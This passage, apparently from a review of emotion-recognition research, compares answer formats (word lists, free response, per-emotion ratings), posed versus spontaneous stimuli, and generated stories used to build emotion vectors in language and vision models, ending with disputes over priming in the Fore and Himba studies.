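The most direct way to measure the effect of a list of answers is to show people the same stimuli with and without one. Betz and colleagues began with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which is used to assess how well people infer mental states. It has 36 black-and-white photographs of eyes, each with four words to choose from. The team recruited 104 people online, gave some the standard version and asked the rest to type one word of their own.

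When the four words were listed, 71% of answers matched the target. Coders first counted a typed word as a match only if it was the target or a synonym in an online thesaurus. By that rule, the odds of a match were 30 times higher with the list, which implies that well under a tenth of the typed answers matched. This strict rule must have excluded some sensible answers, so the coders also tried a much looser one, which accepted any word in the same broad category as the target (positive, negative, neutral or hostile). Only 41% of the typed answers matched under the looser rule.

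Lucky guesses explain some but not all of this gap. Someone who knew 41% of the answers and guessed among four words for the rest would score about 56%, well short of 71%. The four words seem to have helped people reach the answers the test's makers intended.

Giving participants a list of answers can raise scores while making a test worse at distinguishing between groups. Betz and colleagues report that in a similar study with children, Cassels and Birch found 49% agreement with the list and 29% without it, but the version without a list better distinguished typically developing children from those with learning disorders. Its scores also had no significant correlation with a test of verbal ability.

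The second experiment used emoji that Facebook had commissioned to convey emotions without words. Keltner, a prominent defender of basic emotion theory, helped design them from Darwin's descriptions, so they should be among the pictures people can most easily label without a list. The researchers gave 243 Americans either sixteen emotion words to choose from or an empty box for their own answer, and analysed the twelve emoji that had no extra symbols such as tears or hearts. The list raised the odds of a match by a factor of 2.3 under the strict coding rule and 1.4 under a looser one.

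This effect is much smaller than the one for photographs of eyes, and it varied by emotion. People identified disgust, happiness and shyness equally well in both formats. They identified surprise better without the list, at 88% against 77%, but they also overused the word. The awe emoji was called surprised by 30% of those answering freely and 34% of those with the list.

*Words matter when inferring emotions* (2023) repeated the comparison with 64 German speakers, mostly students, who answered freely first and then with a list. It added short clips of whole faces moving from neutral to a posed emotion. The list raised agreement on all four sets of stimuli. The increase was smallest for whole faces, which also had the highest agreement overall. This gives some support to defenders of the original studies, which used whole faces. However, participants had already seen each item once before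 the list appeared, so the words may not explain all of the increase.

A few emoji in the German study, including the one for excitement, scored higher without the list, probably because of the scoring key. German dictionaries give *fröhlich* (cheerful) as a synonym of both amusement and happiness and as a word related to excitement, so one typed word could earn credit for several emoji. With the list, people had to distinguish between these emotions. Free response still depends on the researcher's categories, because someone has to decide which answers to accept.

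### The defence of the list

Ekman replied to Russell in 1994 with new data on the forced-choice format, which he thought settled the question. He also accused Russell of leaving out findings that disagreed with him. Russell and others were not persuaded, but later studies by defenders of universality addressed specific parts of Russell's objection and deserve to be taken seriously.

In 1999 Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner showed photographs of faces to people in the United States and India and asked them to say in their own words what had happened to make the person look like that. Only afterwards did they offer a list of words. For most of the well-known expressions, people described situations and feelings that fitted the expected emotion, and the list led to similar conclusions. The results formed a gradient, from expressions that nearly everyone understood to ones that few did. So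 some of the agreement does not depend on a list. But the method has the weakness that the German study exposed, because somebody has to decide whether a story about a quarrel counts as anger.

Frank and Stennett (2001), in *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion*, kept the list and added the option "none of these terms are correct". This addressed a limitation of Russell's 1993 experiment, in which people who may have wanted to reject every word could not. With the new option, people no longer agreed on wrong labels and chose "none" for a novel expression, as an honest respondent should for a face like the one called pax. Agreement on the standard expressions stayed above chance, and adding four more emotion words didn't change the pattern.

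Frank and Stennett concede that the original format may have been prone to artificial agreement, and argue that adding a "none" option fixes this. The option does prevent forced consensus on a wrong answer, but people still get help from reading the answer words, and "above chance" remains a weak standard. Someone who can only tell pleasant from unpleasant would never need the "none" option and would still score above chance.

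Contempt is the hardest case for critics of the list. When people have to name the contempt expression themselves, they usually can't. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) argue from four studies that the problem is the word rather than the face. Their participants reliably matched the expression with situations that cause contempt, but when asked to label those situations, they didn't produce the word either. The first study found that people who chose "contempt" from a list didn't do so by elimination.

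If Matsumoto and Ekman are right, free response can understate what people know, just as a list can overstate it. A person may understand what a raised lip corner means but have no word for it. Matching faces to situations avoids this problem, but Ekman's experience with the fear story shows how much the result then depends on which wrong faces the researcher includes.

In studies of people, participants still agree when they aren't given a list of emotions to choose from, so the list doesn't account for all of the agreement. But in most direct comparisons the list raised agreement a good deal, by an amount that varied with the emotion and the set of pictures. On the whole, then, this evidence doesn't support the strongest version of either position, and no single correction could convert an old forced-choice score into a free-response one.

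### Models with and without a list

Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, ran a similar comparison on seven models that accept images, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and several versions of the open model LLaVA. They asked what emotion a picture would cause in a viewer, rather than what someone in it felt. Four of their five datasets used eight emotions, and the fifth used seven. For the two largest datasets they kept mostly pictures that were hard for a model trained for the task, so the absolute scores are low. GPT-4o's F1 ranged from 0.64 on one dataset to 0.20 on a set of abstract paintings.

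When the researchers removed the list and asked for any emotion word, every model did clearly worse. To score the free answers, a separate program matched each one to the original label it rated closest in meaning. GPT-4o used specific words less often than any other model, and a vague word is easy to match to the wrong label. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the matching rather than how well the models understood the pictures. Bhattacharyya and Wang conclude that GPT-4o needs a list for this kind of task, but they could equally have asked it for a more specific word.

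The list also changed which mistakes the models made. When they were shown the labels, all the models were more likely to give an unpleasant picture a pleasant label than the reverse. Without the labels, all of them except GPT-4o made the opposite mistake more often. A researcher who used only one format might therefore have concluded that the models were optimistic or gloomy, depending on the format.

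Even the order of the words affected some scores. The original prompts listed the emotions alphabetically, and putting the unpleasant ones first lowered the open models' scores but left GPT-4o's unchanged. Researchers can easily address this by shuffling the list for every item and reporting how much the score varies between orders. Developers have since replaced all seven models, and GPT-4o's result suggests that stronger models may be less sensitive to order, though one model is weak evidence.

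Bhattacharyya and Wang also had people look at about 500 of the models' errors. When the model's answer and the official one differed in valence, people usually sided with the official answer. When the two answers were close in valence and arousal, as fear and anger are, people preferred the model's answer more often. If a format allows only one right answer, both kinds of disagreement are scored as equally wrong.

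### A format that hid ability

All the evidence so far suggests that a list of answers makes respondents look more accurate than they are. *EmoNet-Face-HQ*, a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits, seems to have had the opposite effect. Four psychology experts rated each portrait on 40 emotions, from 0 for absent to 7 for very strong. *EmoNet-Face-HQ* then tested a range of models and concluded that, on average, they did not reliably do better than random guessing.

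Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, traced much of this failure to the prompt, which required each model to name exactly 25 emotions for every face. The experts named about eight. A model that detected three emotions in a face had to add 22 others, and the scoring compared each addition with a zero from most of the experts. The testing software discarded any reply with a different number of emotions and asked again, up to 20 times.

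The benchmark also included a second prompt, used on some of the same models, which gave worked examples and did not fix the number of emotions to name. Hallmen and colleagues rescored both sets of answers on the five emotions that the experts agreed about most. They used weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with the first prompt. With the second, it named about five emotions per face and scored 0.432, not far below the 0.468 for agreement between two experts.

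The second prompt differed from the first in several ways, so the demand for 25 emotions may not be the whole explanation. The second prompt also did not help every model, since Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 0.000 with it.

Hallmen and colleagues then ran eleven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in two formats. In the first, the model wrote a list of emotions with ratings. In the second, it answered a separate yes/no question about each of the 40 emotions, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "yes". Average agreement with an individual expert was 0.425 for the written lists and 0.553 for the probabilities. With the probabilities, all eleven models agreed with an expert better than another expert did.

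They separated the effect of the question from the effect of the readout on a subset of 500 portraits. (The first row of the table follows from the difference that they report.)

| How the answer was obtained | Agreement with an expert |
|---|---|
| Written list of ratings | 0.413 |
| Separate question per emotion, answered with a digit from 0 to 7 | 0.472 |
| Same question, average of the digits weighted by their probabilities | 0.521 |
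| Separate yes/no question per emotion, probability of "yes" | 0.527 |
| Two experts compared with each other | 0.454 |

About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time. When a model writes a list, every emotion it leaves out counts as zero, so the list loses any weaker signal of those emotions. For example, Google's Gemma 4 left elation off its list for a portrait in which three of the four experts saw some. When asked about elation directly, it gave "yes" a probability of only 1.1%, but that was higher than its figure for 84% of the other portraits.

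The method is odd because a model that gives "yes" a probability of 1.1%, as in the example, will in practice say no. To turn such probabilities into ratings, Hallmen and colleagues ranked the portraits by probability and gave each one the rating found at the same rank among the experts' ratings. If the experts gave 2% of portraits a 7 for elation, the 2% with the highest probabilities also got a 7. They learned this conversion on half the portraits and applied it to the other half, and they put the written ratings through the same process. Even so, the conversion adds information about how often experts use each rating, which the model didn't supply.

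Without the conversion, the advantage of probabilities shrank from 0.128 to 0.021, and only two of the eleven models scored significantly above the agreement between experts. When the researchers reduced each probability to a yes or no but kept the conversion, the models scored 0.362, worse than with written lists. The high scores therefore show that the models can rank faces by how much elation or anger experts will see in them, but not that a user who asks one of these models about a photograph will get an answer as good as an expert's.

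Two further comparisons make the result less dramatic. The average of three experts, which is a better guide than any one of them, agreed with the fourth at 0.563, and only one model significantly beat that. On 2,052 real photographs of people posing six expressions, including a neutral one, the new method raised accuracy by only three percentage points on average. Removing neutral from both the options and the photographs made the average change in accuracy slightly negative among the ten models whose written answers passed a validity check.

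Hallmen and colleagues found a failure that any user of this method should check for. Three of the eleven models, which normally reason before they answer, gave almost no probability to either "yes" or "no" as their first word, so the ratio between the two was meaningless. Starting each answer with the word "Answer:" solved the problem. Nobody would have noticed it from the scores alone, because the software returns a number either way.

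### Multiple-choice tests and model judges

The best-known result in favour of models comes from multiple-choice tests. In 2025 Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which describe a situation and ask what someone is feeling or what they should do. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with a human average of 56% in the studies that originally validated the tests.

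The human test-takers also chose from a list, so the format alone can't explain why the models scored higher, but it could still have helped the models more. Test writers tend to word the right answer a little more carefully than the wrong ones, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text may be better than a person at detecting such patterns. A simple check is to show the model the options without the situation. If it still scores well above chance, some of the 81% doesn't come from understanding the people described. A second check is to ask the model for an answer before showing it the options, then have raters who don't know the correct answer decide which option it matches.

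The quality of the wrong options matters as well. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* gives the example of a cackling, amused face. If the other choices are anger, sadness and boredom, anyone can find the right answer. The paper recommends using wrong answers that a reasonable person might choose, such as other pleasant emotions. For the message about the absent brother, this would mean replacing anger and disgust with loneliness, nostalgia and regret. Scores would fall, but the remaining correct answers would be better evidence of what the reader had understood. Two options may then both be right, so the test needs a way to give credit for either.

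Forced choice also appears in studies in which models do the grading. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, looked for components inside two models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, that make them write with a particular emotion. They strengthened a component and had five other language models each assign the resulting text to one of twelve emotions. They report producing all 27 emotions in a well-known list with Llama and 23 with Gemma, combining components where necessary.

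Presa and Oliveira calculate that judges answering at random would pass a given emotion only about once in a thousand times. The same comparison with chance made the early face studies look convincing. But judges who can only sort text into four groups, by valence and arousal, would be right a third of the time with twelve equally common emotions, by the rule above. The five judges' mistakes would not be independent either, because language models learn from similar text. If all five tend to call any frightening passage "horror", their agreement is no more informative than one judge's opinion. A better baseline would be text produced by strengthening components for other emotions with the same valence and arousal.

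The wording of the judges' question also greatly affected the results. Llama did much better than Gemma when a passage had to "primarily express" the emotion, but the two were nearly equal when it only had to "plausibly evoke" it. Presa and Oliveira report both versions and explain that Llama tends to name the emotion while Gemma suggests it through scenes and images. The stricter question therefore partly measured how often each model named the emotion.

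### What speaks for each format

The main options differ in what they help the respondent to do, and in how much work they leave for the researcher.

| Format | Reasons to use it | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| One word from a list | Easy to score, and comparable with decades of human studies | Supplies the concepts and allows elimination |
| List with a "none of these" option | Lets respondents reject every word | Still supplies the concepts |
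| Separate rating or yes/no question for each emotion | Allows mixed emotions and faint ones | Names every emotion, and invites some respondents to say yes to all of them |
| Match with a situation | Works for people who lack a word for the emotion | Depends heavily on the wrong options |
| Free response | Shows which concepts respondents use unprompted | Someone has to code the answers, and a missing word can look like missing knowledge |

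Researchers testing models have begun to move towards free response. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on video clips without giving them a fixed set of emotions to choose from, so a model could report several at once or use a culture-specific term. The researchers found only one suitable public dataset, because the others came with closed lists of labels.

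Free response is the better format for testing whether a model knows emotion concepts. A model that writes "he feels guilty about being relieved" has shown more knowledge than a model that picks "guilt" from a list of six words. The researcher should set the rules for accepting answers before seeing any, have two people apply them without knowing which model or condition an answer came from, and check for words that would count as correct for more than one emotion. Betz and colleagues' coders agreed closely when they did this independently, so it is feasible, though tedious.

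Separate ratings make more sense for testing the claim that a model predicts the labels observers give, provided the observers gave ratings too. The answer format should also match the key when the key comes from the person who had the emotion. If CAREBench had allowed readers only one label each, the format would have made them miss many of the writers' emotions.

A "none of these" option matters most when the question is about the model's own state. A model that must say whether it feels happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted or surprised will report an emotion whatever its state, so its answer is not evidence that it feels one. The "none of these" option should be as easy to choose as the others, and its position in the list should vary. A fixed vocabulary causes a related problem in studies of activations, because a probe can detect only the emotions it was built to detect.

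Answer formats are easier to compare in models than in people. A person who has answered freely remembers the item when the list appears, and can't forget the list once they have read it. With a model, a researcher can present the same item in a new conversation for each format, so nothing carries over. This costs only a few cents, so there is little excuse for using only one format. If a model does well with a list but badly in its own words, researchers should not use its list score to predict how it will talk to people about their feelings. If its yes-probabilities are good but its written answers are poor, it can distinguish the emotions, but its users won't benefit until someone changes how the model is asked.

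## Choosing the faces, stories and scenarios

Researchers usually create test stimuli by picking an emotion first, then asking an actor, a writer or a model for a face or story that shows it. Items made this way are easier to label than most of what people see and read. For example, a person who writes a message about still setting a place at dinner for an absent brother has no reason to make the feeling easy to name. Stimuli made to show a chosen emotion can therefore produce high agreement even when respondents answer in their own words.

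### Why posed photographs are easy to label

An actor asked to look angry knows which answer the researcher wants from viewers and makes the face most likely to get it. Viewers may then agree only because they and the actor learned the same stereotype of an angry face from cartoons or the theatre. The usual instructions make this worse because they name the emotion but barely describe the situation, which leaves the actor little to go on except the stereotype. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, a 2021 study by Tuan Le Mau and colleagues, quotes a typical instruction: "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it."

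The makers of photograph sets then discard the weak examples. *The Complex Emotion Expression Database*, for which eight trained actors posed, keeps a picture only if at least half the raters chose the intended word from four options. Suppose a team takes 100 photographs of angry poses, and agreement on them is spread evenly from 10% to 90%, with an average of 50%. If the team keeps only the pictures with at least 50% agreement, the average rises to 70%, even though the raters are no better at reading faces. The remaining pictures are fine for a researcher who needs faces that people call angry, but it is a mistake to use them as evidence of how well people agree.

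The photographs also leave out context. In ordinary life, an observer usually knows what has just happened and who else is in the room, and may need that information to interpret a slight frown. A posed face can be understood without it because the actor conveys the whole message through the expression, so a test without context suits posed faces.

Defenders of posed photographs reply that posing does no harm if the muscle movements match those people make when they feel the emotion, and that researchers can check this. Checking is better than relying on viewers' agreement, but a match shows only that the expression sometimes occurs. Durán and Fernández-Dols found the complete predicted expression in about one emotional episode in eight, so a set of only complete expressions is a poor sample of emotional faces.

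### Posed and spontaneous faces compared

Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020), in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, measured how much difference posing makes. Nine databases contained posed expressions, and the other five contained spontaneous ones, filmed while people watched videos or did tasks meant to cause a particular emotion. The researchers sampled 162 clips and showed them to 124 people, who divided 100 points of confidence among six emotions, "other emotion" and "neutral". The researchers also ran the clips through FACET, a commercial program that classifies expressions.

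People and the program each identified the intended emotion about 65% of the time. Both did better on posed clips than on spontaneous ones, by 0.91 standard deviations for people and 0.50 for the program. People also rated the posed expressions as more intense (4.5 versus 3.7 on a seven-point scale), and they were more accurate on clips they rated as more intense. Krumhuber and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agreement was typically 60% to 80% for posed expressions and 15% to 65% for spontaneous ones, though those studies used different tasks.

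Some of the gap may come from how answers were scored. An answer about a spontaneous clip counted as correct if it matched the emotion that the database's makers had assigned to the clip. If a film meant to disgust someone made them laugh instead, an observer who saw amusement could be correct about the person and still be marked wrong. Posed expressions are easier to identify on average, but not in every database. Two databases of spontaneous expressions, DISFA and DynEmo, scored higher than GEMEP and DaFEx, which used posed expressions and were among the four that people rated most intense.

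The difference matters for software that interprets faces because developers mostly train it on posed faces, as *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* points out. A good score on more posed faces is therefore weak evidence that a program can interpret someone's face on a video call.

### Actors who got a situation instead of an emotion word

Le Mau and colleagues used photographs of professional actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given the actors detailed situations to play, such as a biker coming out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. The researchers asked 839 people to rate the written scenarios for 13 emotions without seeing the photographs. They labelled each scenario with its highest-rated emotion, so the labels did not depend on the actors' faces. Three trained coders recorded the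 muscle movements in 604 photographs.

The actors used the predicted expression with moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise. Anger did not meet that standard, even though it had the most scenarios (128). The study provides much less evidence about awe, shame and contempt, which had two, nine and eleven scenarios respectively.

The researchers also looked for patterns without assuming the 13 categories. They grouped scenarios that had similar ratings and scored how alike the faces in each group were. The score for two faces is twice the number of movements they share, divided by the total number of movements in both. For example, if one face has four movements, another has six and they share two, the score is 0.4. The best grouping had 80 groups, and the typical score was at least 0.4 in 34 of them. One of those 34 resembled the standard fear expression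 and another a mixture of fear and surprise. The other 32 didn't resemble the standard expressions that researchers usually study. In one group the actors made the kind of smile that basic emotion theory assigns to happiness and amusement, but readers had associated the scenarios with interest, pride and surprise as well as happiness.

Many of the groups were more consistent than the 13 emotion categories, which fits the authors' view that people tailor their expressions to the situation. But ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs, and a few faces can easily look alike by chance. The results for the larger categories, such as anger, are better evidence.

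These photographs are still posed, and Schatz chose which ones to publish. A professional actor may also avoid the obvious scowl that an untrained person would make, so the study doesn't show that ordinary faces vary this much. It does suggest that the classic photographs look uniform partly because of what the posers were asked to do.

### The reply from natural video

Defenders of universality have since turned to online videos, in which nobody had asked people to show an emotion for researchers. For *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used one neural network to label the expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and other software to identify the context, such as a wedding or a sports competition. Each expression tended to go with particular contexts, and these associations were 70% preserved across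 12 regions of the world. The videos cover a far wider range of people and situations than any laboratory study.

Critics object that the network learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India. When it labels a face at a Brazilian football match "triumph", it is predicting what those raters would have said. It has no information about what the player felt or what Brazilians would call the expression.

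The objection rules out some conclusions but not the main one. If Cowen's team replaced the sixteen names with numbers, expression 7 would still turn up on similar occasions in different regions. The labels are a bigger problem if the raters used anything besides the face. If they said "triumph" partly because they could see a stadium, the network might have learned to respond to floodlit skin, and its "triumph" label would appear with stadiums everywhere for that reason. Birdwhistell's old objection also applies, since people who post videos online have watched one another's.

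Later work from Cowen's group no longer depends on raters from one country. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate the faces in 4,659 natural images and rate each expression, in their own language, for 48 emotions and mental states. They designed a neural network to predict these ratings from facial movements while ignoring people's appearance and the setting. They found 28 dimensions of expression, with strong evidence that 21 of them are universal. But the study brings back two older problems, because imitated expressions are posed and participants rated a supplied set of terms.

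*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) comes closest to supplying what the photographs lacked. It compares 45,231 videos of people's reactions with the emotions those people experienced, and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one experience from another. This is much better evidence about feeling than viewers' labels. The participants came mainly from North America, Europe and Japan, so the study doesn't show whether the same links exist in societies with little outside contact.

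### Stories written to order

Anthropic made its emotion vectors from stories that Claude wrote. It gave Claude a topic and asked for stories about a character feeling a named emotion. With 171 emotions, 100 topics and 12 stories for each combination, this comes to 205,200 stories. Claude could not use the emotion word or any direct synonym, and had to make the emotion clear to the reader through things like actions, physical sensations, body language, tone of voice and the situation. Anthropic then ran the stories through the same model and recorded its activations.

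The ban on the word is needed because if every fear story contained "afraid", the "afraid" vector might detect only that word. The same topics are also used for every emotion, so that the topic alone doesn't reveal the emotion. For example, in one of the stories about a cancelled surprise party, the character calmly gets on with his work. Ekman's stories for the Fore lacked this second safeguard, since each emotion had its own kind of event.

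But the instruction is otherwise much like the one an actor gets, and the stories read like performances. Anthropic published five examples for each of several emotions. Characters wipe sweaty palms on their jeans in two of the five "nervous" stories and in one "desperate" story. In four of the five "surprised" stories, the character's mouth falls open, as in the standard photograph of surprise. Real people who are surprised or nervous rarely write about their jaws or palms. A vector made from such stories may partly detect how fiction signals an emotion. Anthropic warns that its probes "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

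This can't be the whole explanation, given how the vectors respond to ordinary documents. They also respond to twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, but these are weaker evidence than the documents because researchers wrote each one to suggest a particular emotion, and some make it obvious. For example, the user who forgot a mother's birthday says "I feel terrible", and the one whose coworker stole the credit wants to scream.

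Claude also both wrote and read the stories, and it is likely to recognise its own habits in describing nervousness. In Hollowell (2026), *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Claude wrote a new set of stories and Google's Gemma 2 read them. The emotions were arranged in a broadly similar way to those in the original study, so the original result doesn't depend on a model reading its own work. It could still depend on Claude's style, because Claude wrote both sets of stories.

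### A check that almost every story passes

Anthropic checked its stories by reading ten for each of 30 emotions, but it gave no pass rate. Hollowell repeated the check on the new stories and reported that 298 of 300 clearly showed the intended emotion and none contained the banned word. In one of the two failures, the situation would exasperate anyone, but the character never showed any exasperation. In the other, a character who should have been perplexed came across as guilty.

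Hollowell did all the coding alone and checked whether each story fitted its label, which is easier than naming the emotion without seeing the label. The 171 words include "afraid", "scared", "frightened", "terrified", "nervous" and "anxious", and a story about sweaty palms would fit almost any of those six.

The harder test can give very different results. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the image-reading model Qwen3-VL write 1,200 stories for each of six emotions, using much the same prompt, and then classify them. For the emotion with the lowest score, it identified only 82 of its own 1,200 stories. With stories by Google's Gemini, the lowest figure was 622. The writers are different from Hollowell's, and the model is a weaker reader than a person, so these numbers don't contradict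 Hollowell's. But they show that a story can fit its label and still leave a reader unable to name the emotion, and that this happens much more with some writers than with others.

Even if the 298 stories are as clear as they seem, their clarity is a limitation as well as a strength. They may be too easy a test, like an eye chart with only the largest letters. The prompt asked for one emotion, clearly conveyed, so the stories leave out people who are relieved and ashamed of it, people who are angry but polite, and people who don't know what they feel, all of whom are common in real accounts. A vector's success on these stories doesn't show whether it would respond sensibly to the message about the absent brother.

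### What changes when the source changes

The effect of the writer is easiest to see when writer and reader are varied separately. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Apertus and Gemma 4, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. Each model then read both sets. The researchers found the two main directions along which the emotion vectors differed and compared them with human ratings of valence and arousal. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer (processing stage) of the model.

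| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence correlations hardly depend on which model wrote the stories, but the arousal correlations nearly double or more than double with Gemma's stories. A researcher who had only the Apertus stories might have reported that these models barely represent arousal. Familiarity with its own writing can't explain the difference, because Apertus also did better on Gemma's stories than on its own. van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they haven't tested this. Nine stories per emotion is a small sample, and picking the best layer inflates all the correlations, but the same pattern appeared in both models that read the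 stories.

Xing and colleagues compared a wider range of material. They used three sets of generated stories, two collections of real face photographs (AffectNet and RAF-DB), generated portraits, and generated scenes with an emotional atmosphere. For each source, they computed vectors for six emotions in three models. They ranked the 15 pairs of emotions by how far apart their vectors were, and correlated the rankings. The median correlation was 0.95 between different models given the same source, and 0.66 between different sources in the same model. The choice of material therefore affected the rankings more than the choice of model did, at least among these three models, two of which have related language components.

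RAF-DB accounted for most of the difference. Its median correlation with the other sources was 0.04, compared with 0.75 among the rest. The researchers also used each vector to search a set of labelled photographs for the closest matches. With Qwen3-VL, 80% of the top 50 matches for the AffectNet disgust vector were labelled disgust. For the RAF-DB vector, only 8% were, and nearly all the others were labelled happy or neutral. The RAF-DB vector still separated disgust from the other five emotions fairly well in a direct comparison, so it had not simply failed. The disgust label seems to cover different kinds of face in the two collections.

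Agreement with human arousal ratings also depended heavily on the source. The average correlation across the three models ranged from 0.22 for the generated portraits to 0.89 for RAF-DB. The exact figures deserve little weight because, with only six emotions, one misplaced emotion can change a correlation a lot.

### Generated portraits are posed faces

The prompt for the portraits asked for a person "feeling" a named emotion, with an "expressive face". This puts the image generator in much the same position as Ekman's actors. It produces what usually goes with the word in its training pictures, many of which were probably posed too. The portraits don't show real people, so no one can check the labels against what someone felt.

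Generated portraits let a researcher vary age or lighting while keeping the requested emotion the same, and publish the result without anyone's permission. Xing and colleagues also avoided preselection by keeping every portrait they generated. But scores on such pictures, including the high scores that Hallmen and colleagues reported on EmoNet-Face-HQ, are evidence about how faces are depicted.

Xing and colleagues separately tested how preselection would have changed their results by keeping only the items that Qwen3-VL classified correctly and recomputing all the vectors. For InternVL3.5 on the AffectNet photographs, agreement with human arousal ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.63. Random subsets of the same size stayed at 0.03, so the rise came from the selection, not the smaller sample. On RAF-DB, the same model's agreement fell from 0.94 to 0.79. Filtering therefore raised or lowered agreement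 depending on the source of the items, although researchers often describe it as removing noise.

Video clips are closer to life than portraits, but the people in them may still be acting. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, tested models on two collections of "in-the-wild" clips, one of which, DFEW, consists of scenes from films. Shuffling the frames barely changed the models' accuracy, which suggests that they were treating each clip as a set of unordered still photographs. Developers have since replaced several of the models, but shuffling the frames is a simple test for any new one that is supposed to follow an expression as it changes.

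### Better material

The best stimulus for a claim about what people feel is something they wrote or did for their own reasons, together with their own report of the emotion. Messages and diary entries would do, if the writers agree to their use and report soon afterwards what they felt. The researcher should also test readers and models on versions without any sentence that states the emotion, as in CAREBench. Natural texts are expensive to collect, but a study can use generated stories to build a probe and a few hundred natural ones to test whether it works on anything else.

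Researchers who need generated stories can leave the emotion out of the prompt, give the writer a situation, and let the character react, as Schatz did with his actors. Several readers who haven't seen the prompt would then name the emotions. Some stories would be mixed or unclear, and these should stay in the set with a record of how the readers divided. If three readers say "lonely" and two say "relieved", a model that gives some weight to both is more accurate than one that is certain of either. Researchers should report results for clear and unclear stories separately. If they have to discard stories, they should say how many and by what rule, and compare the result with the result from a random subset of the same size.

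Relying on one writer's stories is risky. A study could instead collect stories from people and from two models by different developers, then have three models read them all. A result that appears in all nine combinations of writer and reader is probably about emotion concepts in models of this kind, while one that appears only with one writer's stories is more likely to be about how that writer describes emotion. Hollowell proposes a test of this sort and notes that earlier findings point to different outcomes. In van der Ben's experiment, arousal depended on the stories, but Maheswaran and Desarkar found that they could swap emotion vectors from different datasets with little loss.

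Studies should report results for each source separately. In Xing's study, arousal agreement averages about 0.54 across seven sources, but only the Gemini stories, at 0.55, are close to that average. The other six sources each differ from it by at least 0.19.

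## Writing instructions that do not give away the answer

Charles Darwin sent 16 questions to Englishmen living or travelling abroad to find out whether people elsewhere made the same faces as the English. One asked whether people express astonishment by opening their eyes and mouth wide and raising their eyebrows. Ekman points out that this wording suggests the answer, and that Darwin should have described the face and asked what emotion it showed. Even that question assumes that the face shows an emotion. Both questions are examples of priming, which is anything in a procedure that makes the expected answer more likely before the respondent has judged the stimulus. A list of emotion words, a translator, a comprehension check or the first line of a prompt can also have this effect.

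### Hints in the Fore fieldwork

Richard Sorenson, a co-author of the 1969 study, published his own account of the Fore fieldwork in the 1970s. He described conditions in which answers could easily have leaked, since the researchers depended on translators, who could give hints without meaning to, and people who had done the task talked about it with people who had not. Russell relied on this account when he argued that Ekman's team had led the Fore to the right answers.

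Talk among participants would make their answers more alike, but they could just as well settle on an answer the researchers didn't expect. A translator who knew the expected answer would push everyone towards it. Neither kind of leak explains the uneven results very well. A translator who was giving away the answers would presumably have helped with the fear story too, yet adults often chose the surprised face for it.

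Ekman replied that Sorenson was present only in the first year, before the team had developed its safeguards against influencing people, and never saw the 1971 study. He added that Sorenson was working as a cinematographer and had no training in such research. The point about dates is stronger. If it is right, Sorenson's account casts little doubt on the 1971 results and probably more on the Fore scores in the 1969 paper. Ekman also conceded that no precaution can rule out unnoticed hints.

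Ekman also made some observations without giving any instructions, so nobody could have coached the people he observed. He recorded two men playing their Jews' harps, filmed their faces as he played the tape back to them, and saw happiness mixed with surprise. He once angered a woman by looking straight at her in public, and saw the expression he had already identified as anger. But he knew what had just happened when he interpreted these faces, so his expectations could have influenced how he scored them.

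### The Himba dispute

A later argument about coaching concerned a study of the Himba, who live in remote villages in north-western Namibia. In *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations*, Sauter, Eisner, Ekman and colleagues (2010) used sounds such as screams and laughs rather than faces. Participants heard a short story that named an emotion, then two sounds, and chose the sound that fitted the story. The researchers adapted the stories to each culture. According to *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, the English story about achievement described someone who was offered a job, and the Himba version described someone who killed a lion alone.

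Himba and Western listeners each recognised the other group's sounds for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They recognised additional emotions only in sounds from their own group. Sauter's team took this as support for universality.

Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, played similar sounds to the Himba and got a different result. They first asked 24 Himba and 24 visitors to a Boston museum to say in their own words what emotion they heard. The Himba called laughter amusement or something similar 79% of the time, slightly more often than the Americans did. They also called screams fear, but used that word for many other sounds too. For the other seven emotions, fewer than 5% of their answers matched the expected emotion.

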